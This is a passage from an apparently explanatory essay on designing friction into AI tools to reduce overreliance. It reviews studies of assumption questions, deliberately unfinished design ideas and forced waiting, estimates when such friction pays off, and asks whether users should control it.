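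The two kinds of question differed in how they were written as well as in the type of thinking they required. GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice answers about the assumptions behind each step, while the what-if questions followed a fixed template. A specific answer about a faulty step could work as a hint. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking. After the assumption question, they returned to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI had assumed it had information that the source document didn't contain.

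### Unfinished ideas for designers

With a plan, friction is meant to expose mistakes. Designers looking for ideas have a different problem, which is that they may settle on the AI's first suggestion and stop looking. Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, gave six designers deliberately unfinished ideas to see whether they would add more of their own. The designers had seven minutes for each of four briefs, such as a product to help students work in groups. They first used an ordinary AI tool, then three versions with friction:

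1. The tool hid every second word of its ideas.
2. It displayed the words slowly, one at a time.
3. It described its ideas in cryptic metaphors.

Four of the designers used at least some of this friction. They picked out keywords from the broken text and came up with ideas while the slow text appeared. One went from a labyrinth metaphor to a maze and then to a game app. Chen and Gero had rejected a similar design, which replaced some nouns with symbols, because it made replies too hard to read. Broken text may suit designers better because they can start from a word or two, without the whole sentences that someone writing a paragraph needs.

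The other two designers disliked all three versions. One, who valued speed and had copied the ordinary tool's ideas word for word, called the friction annoying and said, "I want it to give me the ideas so I can move on." The other treated the slow text as a fault and gave up on the metaphors, saying that interpreting them hurt their brain.

Kocaballi and colleagues suggest that people differ in "friction disposition", or how readily they treat an obstacle as an invitation. Before the tasks, they had judged from interviews that the two designers who didn't engage with the friction had a low tolerance for ambiguity, which is consistent with this idea. But the study had only six participants, and the metaphors always came last, when everyone was most tired. Wanting usable ideas within seven minutes is also reasonable and doesn't necessarily indicate discomfort with ambiguity. The study mainly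 examined how the designers worked, so it can't show whether the four who engaged with the friction produced better designs than the two who didn't.

### Which frictions earn their cost

The meal experiment allows a rough calculation. Forcing raised the share of right ingredients by 19 points when the AI was wrong and seems to have lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same at other error rates, forcing would produce more right answers only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time:

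*break-even error rate = 5 ÷ (5 + 19) = 21%*

Suppose that accepting a bad suggestion does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one. The 19 becomes 190, and the break-even rate falls to about 3%. This leaves out the time that forcing takes, which would raise both figures. As AI makes fewer mistakes, friction on every reply becomes harder to justify on accuracy grounds, except where an error could do serious damage. A tool could instead add friction only to replies that are especially likely to be wrong or whose effects would be hard to undo.

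Learning is a better reason for friction when the AI is usually right. A student who copies a correct answer may remember none of it, so one-sentence replies or questions could be worth an extra three minutes. They aren't worth the extra time for someone who needs a routine email and will never have to recall it.

Friction is also easier to justify when it produces something useful for the task. Someone who finds an assumption in a plan can correct it, and a position they write down can shape the essay, but holding down four keys produces nothing useful. Even with only 24 participants, the evidence against the keys and the timer is fairly convincing, because participants could explain exactly how the designs got in their way and other frictions gave similar benefits without hiding the text. Assumption questions are promising but unproven.

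### Should adults choose their own level of effort?

A competent adult who wants a quick answer can reasonably object to software that makes them do extra work first. They may already know the subject, plan to check the answer elsewhere or not care much about the result. The tool can't detect any of this, so it may make someone repeat thinking they did an hour ago. Chen and Gero's participants often wanted to turn friction on for some tasks and off for others. Kocaballi and colleagues also recommend letting people bypass friction, since it drives them away when they can't.

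The objection is strongest when people know what they are giving up. But *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes overreliance as typically unintentional. A person who accepts a wrong answer because it sounds confident still wanted the right one, and asking them to stop and look may help them get it.

The mistake may also harm other people. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that an AI had invented. Wanting to save effort did not excuse the lawyers, because their client and the court depended on the brief. An employer or a court can fairly require a check in such a case, as hospitals require checklists, without every chatbot having to impose one on everyone.

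For personal tasks, optional friction respects people's choices but may miss the people it would help most. The designer who copied the AI's ideas word for word was also one of the two who wanted no friction. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people generally preferred to avoid mental effort, so many would presumably leave an optional setting off.

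People may still accept effort that serves a goal they have chosen. Chen and Gero point to ChatGPT's Study Mode, which OpenAI introduced in July 2025 to guide people through problems step by step. A student could turn it on at the start of term, when learning matters more to them than finishing that night's homework. Honesty about the friction also matters, because people can't decide whether a pause is worth their time if it is disguised as slow processing. In the meal experiment, the waiting screen read "processing the image", although the delay was deliberate.

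None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people would keep using friction they could turn off. Chen and Gero propose following users over days or weeks to see when they turn it on and why.
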